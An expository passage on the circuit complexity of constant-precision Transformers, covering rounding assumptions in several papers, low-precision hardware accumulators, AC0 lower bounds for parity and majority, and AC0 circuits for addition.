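Sums over the width of the network raise the same issue. Suppose the vector at one position already holds all $n$ input bits, as polynomial width allows. A row of a feed-forward matrix can add these bits and subtract $n/2$ by giving constant coordinates weight −1. If the machine computes this sum exactly, the sign of the sum gives the majority vote, and a final rounding with saturation preserves that sign. The AC0 bound for polynomial width therefore needs a restriction on matrix products as well as on attention.

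### What different papers mean by fixed precision

Li and colleagues point out that earlier proofs of the TC0 bound, including Merrill and Sabharwal's, implicitly assume that the Transformer computes long sums exactly and rounds only at the end. They consider this unrealistic because machines round after each addition, a practice called iterated rounding.

*Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) also studies fixed precision but reaches a different kind of bound. Its encoders let every position attend to every other, and their numbers have a fixed number of bits before and after the binary point. The proof allows almost any rounding scheme, except that averages over positions "are computed exactly, then rounded". It rewrites attention as one average divided by another because plain sums could overflow.

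They show that a logic with counting can define every language that such an encoder recognises. A formula in this logic can express, for example, that exactly $x$ positions hold a 0, exactly $y$ hold a 1, and $x < y$. The logic can therefore define majority, which is not in AC0. However, it cannot define some easy AC0 languages, such as the strings in which all the 0s precede all the 1s. Its formulas can test whether a position is even or odd, or check other remainders, but they cannot express which of two positions comes first.

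The five-bit example shows that the encoders can count, which an upper bound in a logic that can count does not prove by itself. When the scores are equal, the denominator's average is exactly 1 and the numerator's average is the majority vote. Kolaitis and Sengupta nevertheless cite Chiang and colleagues together with Li and colleagues for the theorem that encoders with a constant number of bits recognise only AC0 languages. That theorem holds under iterated rounding but not for exact averages. Elsewhere in their survey, they correctly credit Chiang and colleagues with a TC0 bound.

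Some later papers leave the sums unrounded on purpose. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) does so to keep the attention weights from vanishing on long inputs. Its Transformers round only the final result of attention and keep any intermediate number that grows like $n$ or shrinks like $1/n$ exact. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) does the same for heads that attend equally to all earlier positions. Each of them outputs

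$$a_i = \text{round}\Big(\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} v_j\Big),$$

which is the operation in the five-bit example.

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, instead accept that the weights vanish. If the format includes 1 and its smallest positive number is $f_{\min}$, at most $1/f_{\min}$ positions can have a nonzero weight in their model, a limit they call the maximum attention span. For E4M3 it is 512, although rounding to the nearest number lets equal weights stay nonzero for up to 1,023 positions. For float32 it is $2^{149}$, about $7 \times 10^{44}$.

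Because the span is bounded, the weighted sum has a bounded number of nonzero terms, so a finite table can describe it. The denominator can still have any number of terms, but none is negative, so finding the rounded total only requires counting up to a fixed threshold. Li and Cotterell conclude that these Transformers recognise exactly the languages definable in a logic with a single operator for the past, which can express that some symbol occurred earlier. This logic is far weaker than AC0 and cannot even express that a string over two letters ends in b. The gap arises because their Transformers have a fixed width and no position vectors, while Li and colleagues allow polynomial width and a different vector for every position.

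Even checking for an earlier symbol takes some care when attention has a bounded span. A head that attends equally to every earlier "a" detects a few of them but returns 0 when there are too many, because each weight rounds to 0. Li and Cotterell fix this with a second layer that attends only to the a's at which the first layer found an earlier "a". There are always few enough of these to keep the weights from rounding to 0.

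The paper also reports on Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. The models learned languages definable in the logic perfectly in at least one run, but their best accuracy was 52.1% on parity and 83.3% on a counting language. A recurrent network reached 100% on both. These results fit the theory, but rounding cannot be the cause of the failures, because the experiments used float32, and 500 symbols is far below both the length at which its sums stall and its attention span.

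*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* distinguishes the two assumptions by the number of bits used inside and outside attention. With a constant number of bits outside and about $\log n$ inside, Transformers have the same power as C-RASP, a small programming language that can count earlier positions and compare the counts. With a constant number in both places, they are only as powerful as Li and Cotterell's logic. With $\log n$ bits inside attention, no algorithm can compute how long the training strings must be to identify the correct network of a given size, even with two layers. With a constant number, strings of length exponential in the network's size are enough.

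Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, round activations and attention weights immediately after computing them, and their definition does not mention partial sums. Their precision is not quite constant, because the mantissa has a fixed size but the exponent of the attention weights needs a number of bits proportional to $\log \log n$ for a context of length $n$, which is about what it takes to represent $1/n$. By their calculation, this growth is slow enough that bfloat16 suffices for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. Their networks also become deeper as the context grows, so the AC0 theorem does not cover them.

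| Work | Treatment of sums over positions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | round after every addition | exactly AC0 at polynomial width |
| Chiang and colleagues | exact average, rounded once | can take a majority vote |
| *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* | exact sums and quotient, rounded once | can take a majority vote |
| Li and Cotterell | constant precision throughout, so only a bounded number of weights are nonzero | counts only up to a fixed threshold |
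| Brösamle and Eckstein | round each weight and the result; no rule for partial sums | weights of $1/n$ survive because the exponent grows |

### What processors do

A model that stores numbers in 4 or 8 bits usually adds them at higher precision. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) note in *Every Bit Counts* that many quantization schemes store values in few bits but often perform the arithmetic in regular precision. When a scheme compresses only the weights, the processor expands them to 16 bits before multiplying.

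Newer hardware multiplies the short numbers directly. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, the matrix units in Nvidia's chips accept FP8, INT8 and INT4 inputs, and Intel and Arm have added INT8 matrix instructions to their general-purpose processors. The accumulator, the register that holds the running sum, still has to be wider than the inputs, because the product of two E4M3 numbers can have eight significant bits and E4M3 has room for only four. INT8 products normally go into a 32-bit integer. The largest possible product is 16,384, so it can add about 131,000 products exactly before any risk of overflow.

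Floating-point accumulators can be less precise than their nominal format. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes training a large language model mostly in FP8 on Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek found that the chips' matrix units kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, this caused relative errors of up to nearly 2%. A 14-bit significand can represent every whole number up to 16,384, so a running sum of 1s would stop growing around there, rather than around 16.8 million as in float32. To reduce the error, DeepSeek moved the partial sum into a true float32 register after every 128 terms.

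Large parts of these models don't use the short format. DeepSeek kept the embeddings, output layer, normalisation and attention computation in bfloat16 or float32. Nvidia did much the same in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), which trained a 12-billion-parameter model with 4-bit matrix products. Embeddings, normalisation, softmax and both matrix products inside attention stayed in 16 or 32 bits, as did about 15% of the other matrix layers. Sums over tokens occur only inside attention in a forward pass, so in both models they ran entirely in the wider formats. FP8 and FP4 were used in matrix products that sum over the width of the network, which is fixed for a given model. Training also used the short formats in the products that compute weight gradients, which sum over the tokens in a batch, but a trained model doesn't compute gradients when it answers.

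Real programs also do not add terms in a single chain, but they remain in AC0. If a processor adds 32 or 128 terms as a block before updating its total, a finite table can describe each block, and adding the block's result still preserves the order of the totals. Splitting a row among a fixed number of processors requires only a fixed number of extra additions at the end.

FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, is a less obvious case. It processes tokens in blocks, keeps track of the highest score so far and shrinks its running totals whenever a higher score appears. Shrinking multiplies a total by a positive number, which preserves order. If the same inputs repeat, the highest score settles after one pass, after which the totals move in one direction until they stop. The automaton is therefore still counter-free, as the proof requires. The argument excludes only a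 tree of additions whose depth grows with the input.

Current systems therefore meet the assumption of iterated rounding, but the constant in "constant precision" has to be the width of the accumulator, which is usually 32 bits even in a model described as 4-bit or 8-bit. That width makes a large difference at ordinary lengths. For example, if a head with equal scores adds 1 for every 1-bit and −1 for every 0-bit in a float32 accumulator, its total is exact for any row of up to 16,777,216 tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens and rounding to bfloat16 preserves the sign, so the head takes a correct majority vote up to that length.

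## Why AC0 circuits cannot take a majority vote

A theorem from the 1980s shows that no AC0 circuits compute majority at every input length, so a network whose running totals stall cannot succeed by counting in some other way. The usual proof first shows that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, which is easier to analyse because flipping any single bit changes the answer. It then builds parity out of majority gates, so AC0 circuits cannot compute majority either.

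### Parity with two levels of gates

For three bits, an OR of four ANDs computes parity, with one AND for each input that has an odd number of 1s:

$$(a \wedge \neg b \wedge \neg c) \vee (\neg a \wedge b \wedge \neg c) \vee (\neg a \wedge \neg b \wedge c) \vee (a \wedge b \wedge c).$$

For $n$ bits this construction takes $2^{n-1}$ ANDs, because half of all inputs are odd, and no OR of ANDs can compute parity with fewer. Suppose an AND ignores some bit. Flipping that bit in an input where the AND outputs 1 changes the parity, but the circuit still outputs 1. Every AND that can output 1 must therefore read all $n$ bits, so it outputs 1 on only one input, and the circuit needs a separate AND for each odd input. An AND of ORs needs just as many gates. Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984), in *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, credit the exponential bound at depth 2 to work by Lupanov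 from 1961.

Majority is hard at depth 2 for a similar reason. If an AND outputs 1 on an input with exactly $n/2$ ones, it must read every one of those 1s. Otherwise we could change an unread 1 to 0, and the AND would accept an input with fewer than $n/2$ ones. Each AND therefore accepts at most one input with exactly $n/2$ ones, so an OR of ANDs that computes majority needs at least one AND for every group of $n/2$ inputs.

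A third level of gates makes a parity circuit much smaller. To compute the parity of 100 bits, we can split them into ten blocks of ten. An AND of 512 ORs can compute each block's parity or its negation, and an OR of 512 ANDs can combine the ten block parities. The two adjacent levels of ANDs merge, leaving a depth-3 circuit with 10,753 gates, whereas a depth-2 circuit needs more than $6 \times 10^{29}$. *PARITY ∉ AC0* (Shafer, 2018) shows that at depth $d$, blocks of $n^{1/(d-1)}$ bits give a circuit of size $2^{\Theta(n^{1/(d-1)})}$. This still grows faster than any polynomial, but proving a superpolynomial lower bound requires ruling out every polynomial-size circuit of depth $d$.

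### Fixing most of the inputs at random

We could prove that AC0 circuits cannot compute majority if we could turn any small circuit of depth $d$ into a small circuit of depth $d-1$, and repeat this down to depth 2. Every Boolean function can be written both as an OR of ANDs and as an AND of ORs. In a depth-3 circuit that is an OR of ANDs of ORs, we could therefore rewrite each AND of ORs as an OR of ANDs. The top two levels would then both be ORs, so we could merge them. But this rewriting can make the circuit exponentially larger. For example, $(a \vee b) \wedge (c \vee d) \wedge (e \vee f)$ becomes an OR of eight ANDs, and with $m$ pairs instead of three there are $2^m$ ANDs.

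Furst and colleagues got around this by first setting most of the inputs to random values, an operation called a restriction. After any restriction, parity becomes either the parity of the remaining bits or its negation. But a single 0 fixes the output of an AND gate, and a single 1 fixes the output of an OR gate. If we set nine tenths of the inputs by coin flips, an AND of 100 different bits has only about a $10^{-26}$ chance of receiving no 0. A gate with few inputs may not have its output fixed, but it will probably have hardly any free inputs left.

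In their proof, each input stays free with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. A first restriction leaves every bottom gate with at most a constant number of inputs. After a second restriction, every two-level piece at the bottom depends on at most a constant number of bits, so rewriting it to remove a level from the circuit increases its size by at most a constant factor. Enough inputs stay free that the circuit's size is still polynomial in the number of free inputs. If $d$ is the smallest depth at which polynomial-size circuits compute parity, this procedure would produce such circuits at depth $d-1$, which is a contradiction.

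This is enough to rule out AC0 circuits, but the lower bound it gives on circuit size is only slightly above polynomial, at $n^{\log\log\log n}$ for depth 3. Ajtai independently found a slightly stronger bound, and Yao proved the first exponential one in 1985. A year later, Håstad's *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* proved a bound close to the best possible.

### The switching lemma

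Håstad's main tool was a much sharper estimate of how far a random restriction simplifies two levels of gates. Take an OR of ANDs in which each AND reads at most $k$ bits. Choose a random fraction $p$ of the inputs to stay free, with $p < 1/5$, and set the others by coin flips. In Shafer's version, the switching lemma states that for every $t$

$$\Pr\big[\text{no AND of ORs with at most } t \text{ bits per OR computes the result}\big] < (10pk)^t .$$

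The same holds with AND and OR exchanged. *Separating Circuits* (2021) has a 5 in place of the 10.

The bound does not depend on $n$ or the number of ANDs. Suppose each AND has at most 10 inputs and we keep one input in 200 free. With $t = 20$, the failure probability is below $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, even if the formula has billions of ANDs. If a circuit contains a million such formulas, their failure probabilities add up to less than 1, so at least one restriction switches all of them.

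Håstad's original proof used conditional probabilities. Shafer presents a later one by Razborov, which counts restrictions instead. Call a restriction bad if the function it leaves behind cannot be switched. From any bad restriction we can make a longer one by setting $t$ more bits in a particular way, and write a short note from which, together with the longer restriction, we can recover the original. Each extra bit belongs to an AND that we can find again from the longer restriction. The note therefore only has to give the bit's place among the AND's $k$ inputs, plus two more bits of information, which allows $4k$ possibilities per extra bit. Different bad restrictions must produce different pairs, so

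$$\text{number of bad restrictions} \;\le\; (4k)^t \times \text{number of restrictions with } t \text{ more bits set}.$$

When few inputs are free, the ratio of longer restrictions to original ones is small, below $(2p/(1-p))^t$. Multiplying the two factors shows that the fraction of bad restrictions is less than $(8pk/(1-p))^t$, which is at most $(10pk)^t$ when $p < 1/5$.

### Removing one level at a time

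Suppose that a circuit of depth $d$ computes the parity of $n$ bits. We first push all NOT gates down to the inputs and arrange the other gates in alternating levels of ANDs and ORs, which at most roughly squares the size. Let $s$ be the number of gates after this step, with logarithms to base 2. Shafer then proceeds as follows:

1. Keep one input in 20 free. The lemma with $k = 1$ and $t = \log s$ gives each bottom gate a failure probability below $1/s$. Some restriction therefore works for all of them, and afterwards no bottom gate needs more than $\log s$ inputs.
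2. Keep a fraction $1/(20 \log s)$ of the remaining inputs free. The lemma with $k = t = \log s$ again gives a failure probability below $1/s$, so we can switch the bottom two levels everywhere. The second level now has the same type of gate as the third and merges with it.
3. Repeat step 2 until the depth is 2, which takes $d-2$ rounds in all.

Switching may create a huge number of new gates at the bottom. The argument still works because the lemma's bound does not depend on the number of bottom gates, and there are never more than $s$ gates above the bottom level.

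At the end we have, say, an OR of ANDs with at most $\log s$ inputs each. We can now make the circuit constant by choosing one AND and setting its inputs so that it outputs 1. The OR then outputs 1 whatever the other bits are. Parity, however, still depends on every free bit. The circuit can only be correct if no free bit is left, so the number of free bits before this last step was at most $\log s$:

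$$\frac{n}{20\,(20 \log s)^{d-2}} \;\le\; \log s, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad s \;\ge\; 2^{\,n^{1/(d-1)}/20}.$$

Håstad's own bound for circuits of depth $d$, valid once $n$ exceeds the $d$-th power of some constant, is

$$\text{size} \;>\; 2^{\,(1/10)^{d/(d-1)}\, n^{1/(d-1)}} \;=\; \exp\!\big(\Omega(n^{1/(d-1)})\big),$$

where $\Omega$ stands for "at least a constant times". The block construction shows that only the constant can improve. At any fixed depth the bound eventually overtakes every polynomial, although for circuits as deep as those that imitate real Transformers this happens only at enormous lengths. If the size has to stay polynomial, the depth must grow at least in proportion to $\log n / \log\log n$, and that depth is also enough.

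Small circuits cannot even approximate parity. Håstad (2012), in *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits*, proved that a circuit of depth $d$ and size $S$ has a correlation of at most

$$2^{-\Omega(n/(\log S)^{d-1})}$$

with parity, so on random inputs a polynomial-size circuit of fixed depth hardly does better than a coin flip. The parity bound has also reached proof-checking software: *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) expresses restrictions and the lemmas about them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

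### From parity to majority

Furst and colleagues extend their result from parity to majority by showing that majority gates can be used to count 1s. Let $P_k$ be the test of whether at least $k$ of $n$ bits are 1. One majority gate can compute $P_k$ if we add $2k - n$ constant zeros to its inputs when $k$ is above $n/2$, or $n - 2k$ constant ones when $k$ is below $n/2$. For example, with five bits and $k = 4$, adding three zeros gives eight inputs, and at least half of them are 1 exactly when at least four of the original five are.

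The number of 1s is exactly $k$ when $P_k$ holds and $P_{k+1}$ does not. Parity asks whether this happens for some odd $k$:

$$\text{parity} = (P_1 \wedge \neg P_2) \vee (P_3 \wedge \neg P_4) \vee (P_5 \wedge \neg P_6) \vee \cdots$$

If AC0 circuits could compute majority, we could replace each majority gate in this formula with such a circuit. The formula has at most about $n$ of these gates, each with at most $2n$ inputs, so the resulting circuit would compute parity with constant depth and polynomial size. Since AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, they cannot compute majority either.

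Håstad also proves the exponential bound for majority without using parity. He chooses a restriction that simplifies the circuit and sets equally many bits to 1 and to 0. The remaining function is then the majority of the free bits, and the rest of the proof works as before because majority is also hard for depth-2 circuits.

### Gates that count modulo a prime

Parity gates cannot replace majority gates in the same way. Furst and colleagues conjectured that AC0 circuits could not compute majority even with parity gates added. Random restrictions are of little use for proving this, because a parity gate stays a parity gate however many of its inputs we set. Razborov instead proved the conjecture by replacing circuits with polynomials. *Algebraic Methods in the Theory of Lower Bounds for Boolean Circuit Complexity* (Smolensky, 1987) extended the result to gates that count modulo any fixed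 prime.

For circuits with gates that test whether the number of 1s is divisible by 3, we do all arithmetic modulo 3. NOT gates and these divisibility gates have exact polynomials of low degree. NOT $y$ is $1 - y$. The divisibility gate is $(y_1 + \cdots + y_m)^2$, which is 0 if the number of 1s is divisible by 3 and 1 otherwise, because 1 and 2 both square to 1 modulo 3. An OR of $m$ bits is harder, since its exact polynomial has degree $m$.

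A random sum gives a good substitute. Choose each coefficient $r_i$ at random from 0, 1 and 2, and compute $(r_1y_1 + \cdots + r_my_m)^2$. If all the bits are 0, the result is 0, as it should be. If some bit is 1, the sum is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, so the result is correct with probability 2/3. Taking the OR of $k$ independent attempts gives a polynomial of degree $2k$ with an error probability of at most $3^{-k}$, regardless of $m$. Some particular choice of coefficients must do at least as well as the average, so we can fix the coefficients and get a polynomial that is wrong on at most a fraction $3^{-k}$ of all inputs. (An AND is an OR with NOT gates around it.)

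For a circuit of depth $d$ and size $S$, substituting these polynomials into one another gives a single polynomial of degree at most $(2k)^d$. This polynomial disagrees with the circuit on at most a fraction $S/3^k$ of the inputs. Setting $k = n^{1/(2d)}/2$ makes the degree at most $\sqrt{n}$.

Parity is far from every polynomial of degree $\sqrt{n}$. Beame (2008), in *Lower bounds for constant-depth circuits*, proves this by writing $+1$ for the bit 0 and $-1$ for the bit 1, which turns parity into the product $y_1y_2\cdots y_n$. Suppose a polynomial $Q$ of degree $\sqrt{n}$ equals this product on some set $G$ of inputs. Since $y_i^2 = 1$, any product of more than $n/2$ variables equals the full product times the variables it lacks, so on $G$ we can replace it with $Q$ times fewer than $n/2$ variables. Polynomials of degree at most $n/2 + \sqrt{n}$ can therefore express every function on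 $G$. These polynomials have at most $\tfrac{49}{50} \cdot 2^n$ different terms, so $G$ contains at most that many inputs, and $Q$ differs from parity on at least one input in 50.

If the circuit computed parity, its own polynomial would have to be wrong that often. This requires $S/3^k \ge 1/50$, or

$$S \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{50}\, 3^{\,n^{1/(2d)}/2}.$$

The exponent is smaller than in Håstad's bound, but the result covers stronger circuits. The formula for parity above extends it to majority. For circuits with parity gates, we instead use divisibility by 3, which majority gates can test but those circuits cannot. Smolensky's general theorem shows that, for every prime $p$, AC0 circuits with gates that count modulo $p$ still need exponential size to compute majority.

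This goes beyond London and Kanade's ACC0 bound for Transformers whose numbers wrap around on overflow. Ordinary $b$-bit integers wrap around modulo $2^b$, and Smolensky notes that AC0 circuits can build gates that count modulo a power of a prime from gates that count modulo the prime itself. When $b$ is constant, parity gates are therefore enough to simulate these sums, and Transformers that use wrap-around integers cannot compute majority any more than those that use saturating ones.

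The proof works only for moduli that are primes or powers of primes. Modulo 6, nonzero numbers such as 2 and 3 can multiply to 0, so the polynomial argument fails. In 2008 Beame still listed as an open problem whether circuits with gates modulo 6 could solve every problem in NP, which contains many problems that seem far harder than majority. Composite moduli do have some extra power. According to *Smaller ACC0 Circuits for Symmetric Functions*, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a fixed modulus with which depth-3 circuits of counting gates, of size $2^{n^\varepsilon}$, can compute any function of the number of 1s in the input. Depth-3 AC0 circuits need size $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}$ for some of these functions.

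### How far AC0 circuits can count

For any fixed $k$, an AC0 circuit can test whether a row contains at least $k$ ones. It uses one AND for each group of $k$ positions, at most $n^k$ in total, and an OR on top. If $k$ grows with $n$, this circuit is too large, but a better one can count up to any fixed power of $\log n$.

The better circuit groups the positions by their remainders modulo some number, takes the OR of each group, and counts the groups that contain a 1. This count never exceeds the true number of 1s, and it is at least $k$ if $k$ of the 1s have different remainders. For example, if the 1s are at positions 13, 38 and 63, all three have remainder 3 modulo 5, so the count is 1. Modulo 3, their remainders are 1, 2 and 0, so the count is 3. For any $k$ positions, some modulus no larger than a constant times $k^2 \log n$ gives them all different remainders. Grier, Morris and Wu (2026),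 in *QAC0 Contains TC0 (with Many Copies of the Input)*, write the resulting test as a single OR over all moduli in this range. When $k$ is a power of $\log n$, each modulus reduces the $n$ bits to one bit per group, and the number of groups is also bounded by a power of $\log n$.

The circuit still has to count the 1s in these short rows. Håstad, Wegener and colleagues do this in *Optimal Depth, Very Small Size Circuits for Symmetric Functions in AC0* by cutting each row into pieces. A row has at least $L^2$ ones exactly when we can cut it into $L$ pieces with at least $L$ ones each, and at least $L^3$ ones exactly when we can cut it into $L$ pieces with at least $L^2$ ones each. Because the rows are short, a circuit can try all the cuts in parallel. For a threshold of $(\log n)^m$, where $m$ is a constant whole number, depth $m + 3$ is enough, and the number of gates grows more slowly than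 any power of $n$. No polynomial-size circuit can do this with a depth below $m + 1$.

AC0 circuits cannot count much further. Håstad and colleagues quote a theorem, proved independently by Moran and by Brustmann and Wegener in 1987, that describes every AC0 function whose value depends only on the number of 1s. Such a function must have the same value for all counts between $g(n)$ and $n - g(n)$, where $g(n)$ is bounded by some power of $\log n$. AC0 circuits can therefore recognise rows with very few 1s or very few 0s, but cannot test for $\sqrt{n}$ ones, let alone $n/2$.

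Constant-precision Transformers of polynomial width can do everything that AC0 circuits can, so with enough layers they too can count up to $(\log n)^m$. This is higher than any of their running totals can reach. A bfloat16 running total of 1s stalls at 256, whereas $(\log_2 n)^2$ is about 400 for a million bits and keeps growing with $n$.

AC0 circuits can also take approximate votes. *Improving the Space-Bounded Version of Muchnik's Conditional Complexity Theorem via "Naive" Derandomization* (2010) states that, for any fixed margin $\varepsilon$, AC0 circuits can distinguish rows in which the share of 1s is above $\alpha + \varepsilon$ from rows in which it is below $\alpha - \varepsilon$. They may give either answer for rows in between. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, such a circuit is correct whenever the margin is wider than 51 to 49. However, close votes are common in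 random data. About 95% of rows of 10,000 random bits have a share of 1s within one percentage point of a half, and this proportion approaches 100% as the rows get longer.

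## Addition: a few numbers are within reach, many are not

AC0 circuits can add two numbers of any length, even though they cannot compute the majority of their input bits. Each column of the sum contains two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so adding it requires almost no counting. With a long list of numbers, every column contains many digits, and adding them requires the kind of counting that AC0 circuits cannot do.

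### Computing all the carries at once

With the method taught at school, we start at the lowest digits, and every column has to wait for the carry from the column before it. A circuit built this way would have a depth proportional to the number of digits. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *The Complexity of Some Problems*, describe the usual remedy, called carry look-ahead. Number the places from 0, starting at the lowest digit. In binary, a place generates a carry if both of its bits are 1, and passes a carry on if at least one of them is 1. A carry arrives at place $i$ exactly when some lower place generates one and every place in between passes it on:

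$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i} \Big( (a_j \wedge b_j) \;\wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i} (a_k \vee b_k) \Big).$$

For example, 11 + 6 is 01011 + 00110 in binary:

| Place | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number (11) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second number (6) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Generates a carry | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Passes a carry on | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carry that arrives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
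| Sum (17) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only place 1 generates a carry. Places 2 and 3 pass it on, and it ends at place 4, where both bits are 0.

The formula for each carry uses only the input bits, so a circuit can compute all the carries at once. The formula for $c_i$ has $i$ ANDs, so $n$ places need about $n^2/2$ ANDs in total. Each digit of the sum is then the parity of $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$, which an eight-row table can give. The circuit therefore has the same depth for 10 digits as for 10,000.

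This formula has the same form as the one for the switches in a rounded sum. Every place sets the carry to 1, sets it to 0 or leaves it unchanged, so we only need to find the most recent place that set it.

In base $p$, a place generates a carry if its two digits add up to at least $p$. It passes a carry on if they add up to at least $p-1$, because the incoming 1 then brings the total to at least $p$. Feng and colleagues use the correct $p-1$ in their step-by-step rule but print $p-2$ in the closed formula. With $p-2$, 45 + 48 comes out as 193 instead of 93, because the ones generate a carry and the tens, which add up to 8, wrongly pass it on to the hundreds. In binary, $p-2$ is 0, so every place would pass every carry on. The misprint is also in the network they build from the formula, where changing one constant from 5 to 3 corrects it. It does not affect their theorem.

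### A Transformer that adds two numbers

That theorem, their Theorem 4.1, states that constant-precision Transformers with a fixed number of layers and a width proportional to $n^2$ can add any two $n$-digit numbers, in any base and with any fixed number of digits per token.

The network first collects all the digits at the position where it is about to write. It uses the same saturating softmax that Li and colleagues use to collect the input bits of an arbitrary AC0 circuit, so every digit gets a weight of 1 instead of $1/(2n)$. The other tokens get the lowest possible score, so their weights round to 0. The digits' weights of 1 depend on saturation, because on a machine where overflow gives infinity, they would be infinity divided by infinity.

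Feed-forward stages then evaluate the carry formula for every place and compute all the digits of the sum. The width is $n^2$ because each of the $n$ carries needs up to $n$ ANDs. A last block selects the digit for the current position.

The network repeats this whole computation for each token it writes, so writing the highest digit first is no harder than writing the lowest first. Barrington and Maciel describe a sequential machine with little memory that works similarly. It adds from the lowest digit upwards, and to output the highest digit first, it reruns the addition for every digit of the answer.

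The number of bits in this construction depends on the base, because the largest number in the format must be at least $4p$. In Feng and colleagues' fixed-point format, decimal digits require 13 bits, including the sign, and tokens of three decimal digits require 25. Both are constants, but both exceed 8 bits. A network could use a smaller format by representing each digit as several separate bits, since Li and colleagues' converse theorem shows that constant-precision networks can compute everything in AC0.

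### Three numbers, or any fixed number

With three numbers a carry can be as large as 2, and the formula above no longer applies directly. Viola and Nethaji (2009), in *Arithmetic in Log-Depth Circuits*, get around this by replacing the three numbers with two that have the same sum, a technique called carry-save addition. The three bits in a column add up to 0, 1, 2 or 3, which is a two-bit number. The low bits of all these column sums form one new number. The high bits, moved one place to the left, form the other. The low bit is the parity of the three bits in the column and the high bit is their majority. Here is 6 + 7 + 3:

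| | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Second number | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Third number | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Parity of each column | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Majority of each column, moved left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

No column waits for another, so the step has constant depth however long the numbers are. The carry formula then adds 2 and 14.

A longer list takes several rounds, each of which turns every group of three numbers into two. Reducing five numbers to two takes three rounds, and reducing 100 numbers to two takes eleven. The number of rounds is fixed for any fixed number of addends, so the sum stays in AC0. This includes the sums of three and five numbers in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

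Larger bases need fewer rounds. In decimal, eleven digits add up to at most 99, so a table for each column can replace eleven numbers with two in one step. In base $p$, the same method works for $p+1$ numbers, because $(p+1)(p-1) = p^2 - 1$ is the largest two-digit number. Carry-save addition in binary is the case $p = 2$.

The number of rounds grows in proportion to $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of addends. Viola and Nethaji use this to build logarithmic-depth circuits for adding $n$ numbers, but AC0 allows only constant depth.

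### Slowly growing lists

A better method works for lists whose length grows slowly. Barrington and Maciel (2000) state in *Arithmetic and Threshold Circuits* that AC0 circuits can add about $\log n$ numbers of $n$ bits. One way is to count the 1s in each column with lookup tables and then split the numbers into odd and even blocks, a technique they use for shorter numbers.

Suppose we want to add 20 numbers of a million bits each. (The logarithm of a million to base 2 is about 20.)

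1. Count the 1s in each column. A column has 20 bits, so a table with $2^{20}$ rows is enough, which is about as many rows as the numbers have bits. The count is at most 20 and fits into five bits. Writing each bit of each count in its proper place turns the 20 numbers into five.
2. Cut the five numbers into blocks of three columns. A block contains 15 bits, and a table with 32,768 rows adds its five three-bit numbers. The result is at most 35, which fits into six bits, so it takes up its own block and the next one but goes no further. The results from the odd-numbered blocks therefore fit side by side in one number, and those from the even-numbered blocks fit in another.
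3. Add these two numbers with the carry formula.

For longer numbers, the first step reduces $\log n$ numbers to about $\log\log n$, and the second reduces those to two. The tables stay polynomial in size and the depth stays constant. To add $(\log n)^2$ numbers, we can first add them in groups of $\log n$, which leaves $\log n$ numbers, and then add those. Repeating this a fixed number of times lets us add $(\log n)^k$ numbers for any fixed $k$.

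By Li and colleagues' converse theorem, constant-precision Transformers of polynomial width can add lists of this length too, if they have enough layers.

### A sum that takes a majority vote

We can find the majority vote of $k$ bits by adding them and comparing the total with $k/2$. If we also add a suitable constant, one digit of the sum gives the vote, so no comparison is needed.

Let $t$ be the smallest whole number that is at least $k/2$, which is the number of 1s needed to win the vote, and choose $m$ so that $2^m > k$. Add the constant $2^m - t$ to the list. The total is

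$$b_1 + b_2 + \cdots + b_k + (2^m - t) \;=\; 2^m + (\text{number of 1s} - t).$$

If there are at least $t$ ones, the total is at least $2^m$ but less than $2^{m+1}$, so the digit at place $m$ is 1. If there are fewer than $t$ ones, the total is below $2^m$, so that digit is 0.

For five bits, $t = 3$ and $m = 3$, so the constant is 5, or 101 in binary. The bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 contain three 1s, and

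$$1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 101 = 1000 .$$

The bits 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 contain only two, and

$$1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 101 = 0111 .$$

The digit at place 3 is the majority vote in both cases. Preparing the input takes no computation, because the constant depends only on $k$ and the bits go into the sum unchanged. If all the addends have to be single digits, we can write the constant as a sum of 1s. With the smallest suitable $m$, this adds fewer than $2k$ terms. In base $p$ we use $p^m$ instead of $2^m$. In decimal, for example, the constant for five bits is 7, and the two totals are 10 and 09.

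*Addition is exponentially harder than counting for shallow monotone circuits* (2015) studies the same kind of digit, which shows whether $k$ numbers of $N$ bits add up to at least $2^N$.

Feng and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 now follows by contradiction. If constant-precision Transformers with $L$ layers and polynomial width could add every list correctly, the AC0 circuits that simulate them could compute the digit at place $m$ and therefore majority, which AC0 circuits cannot compute.

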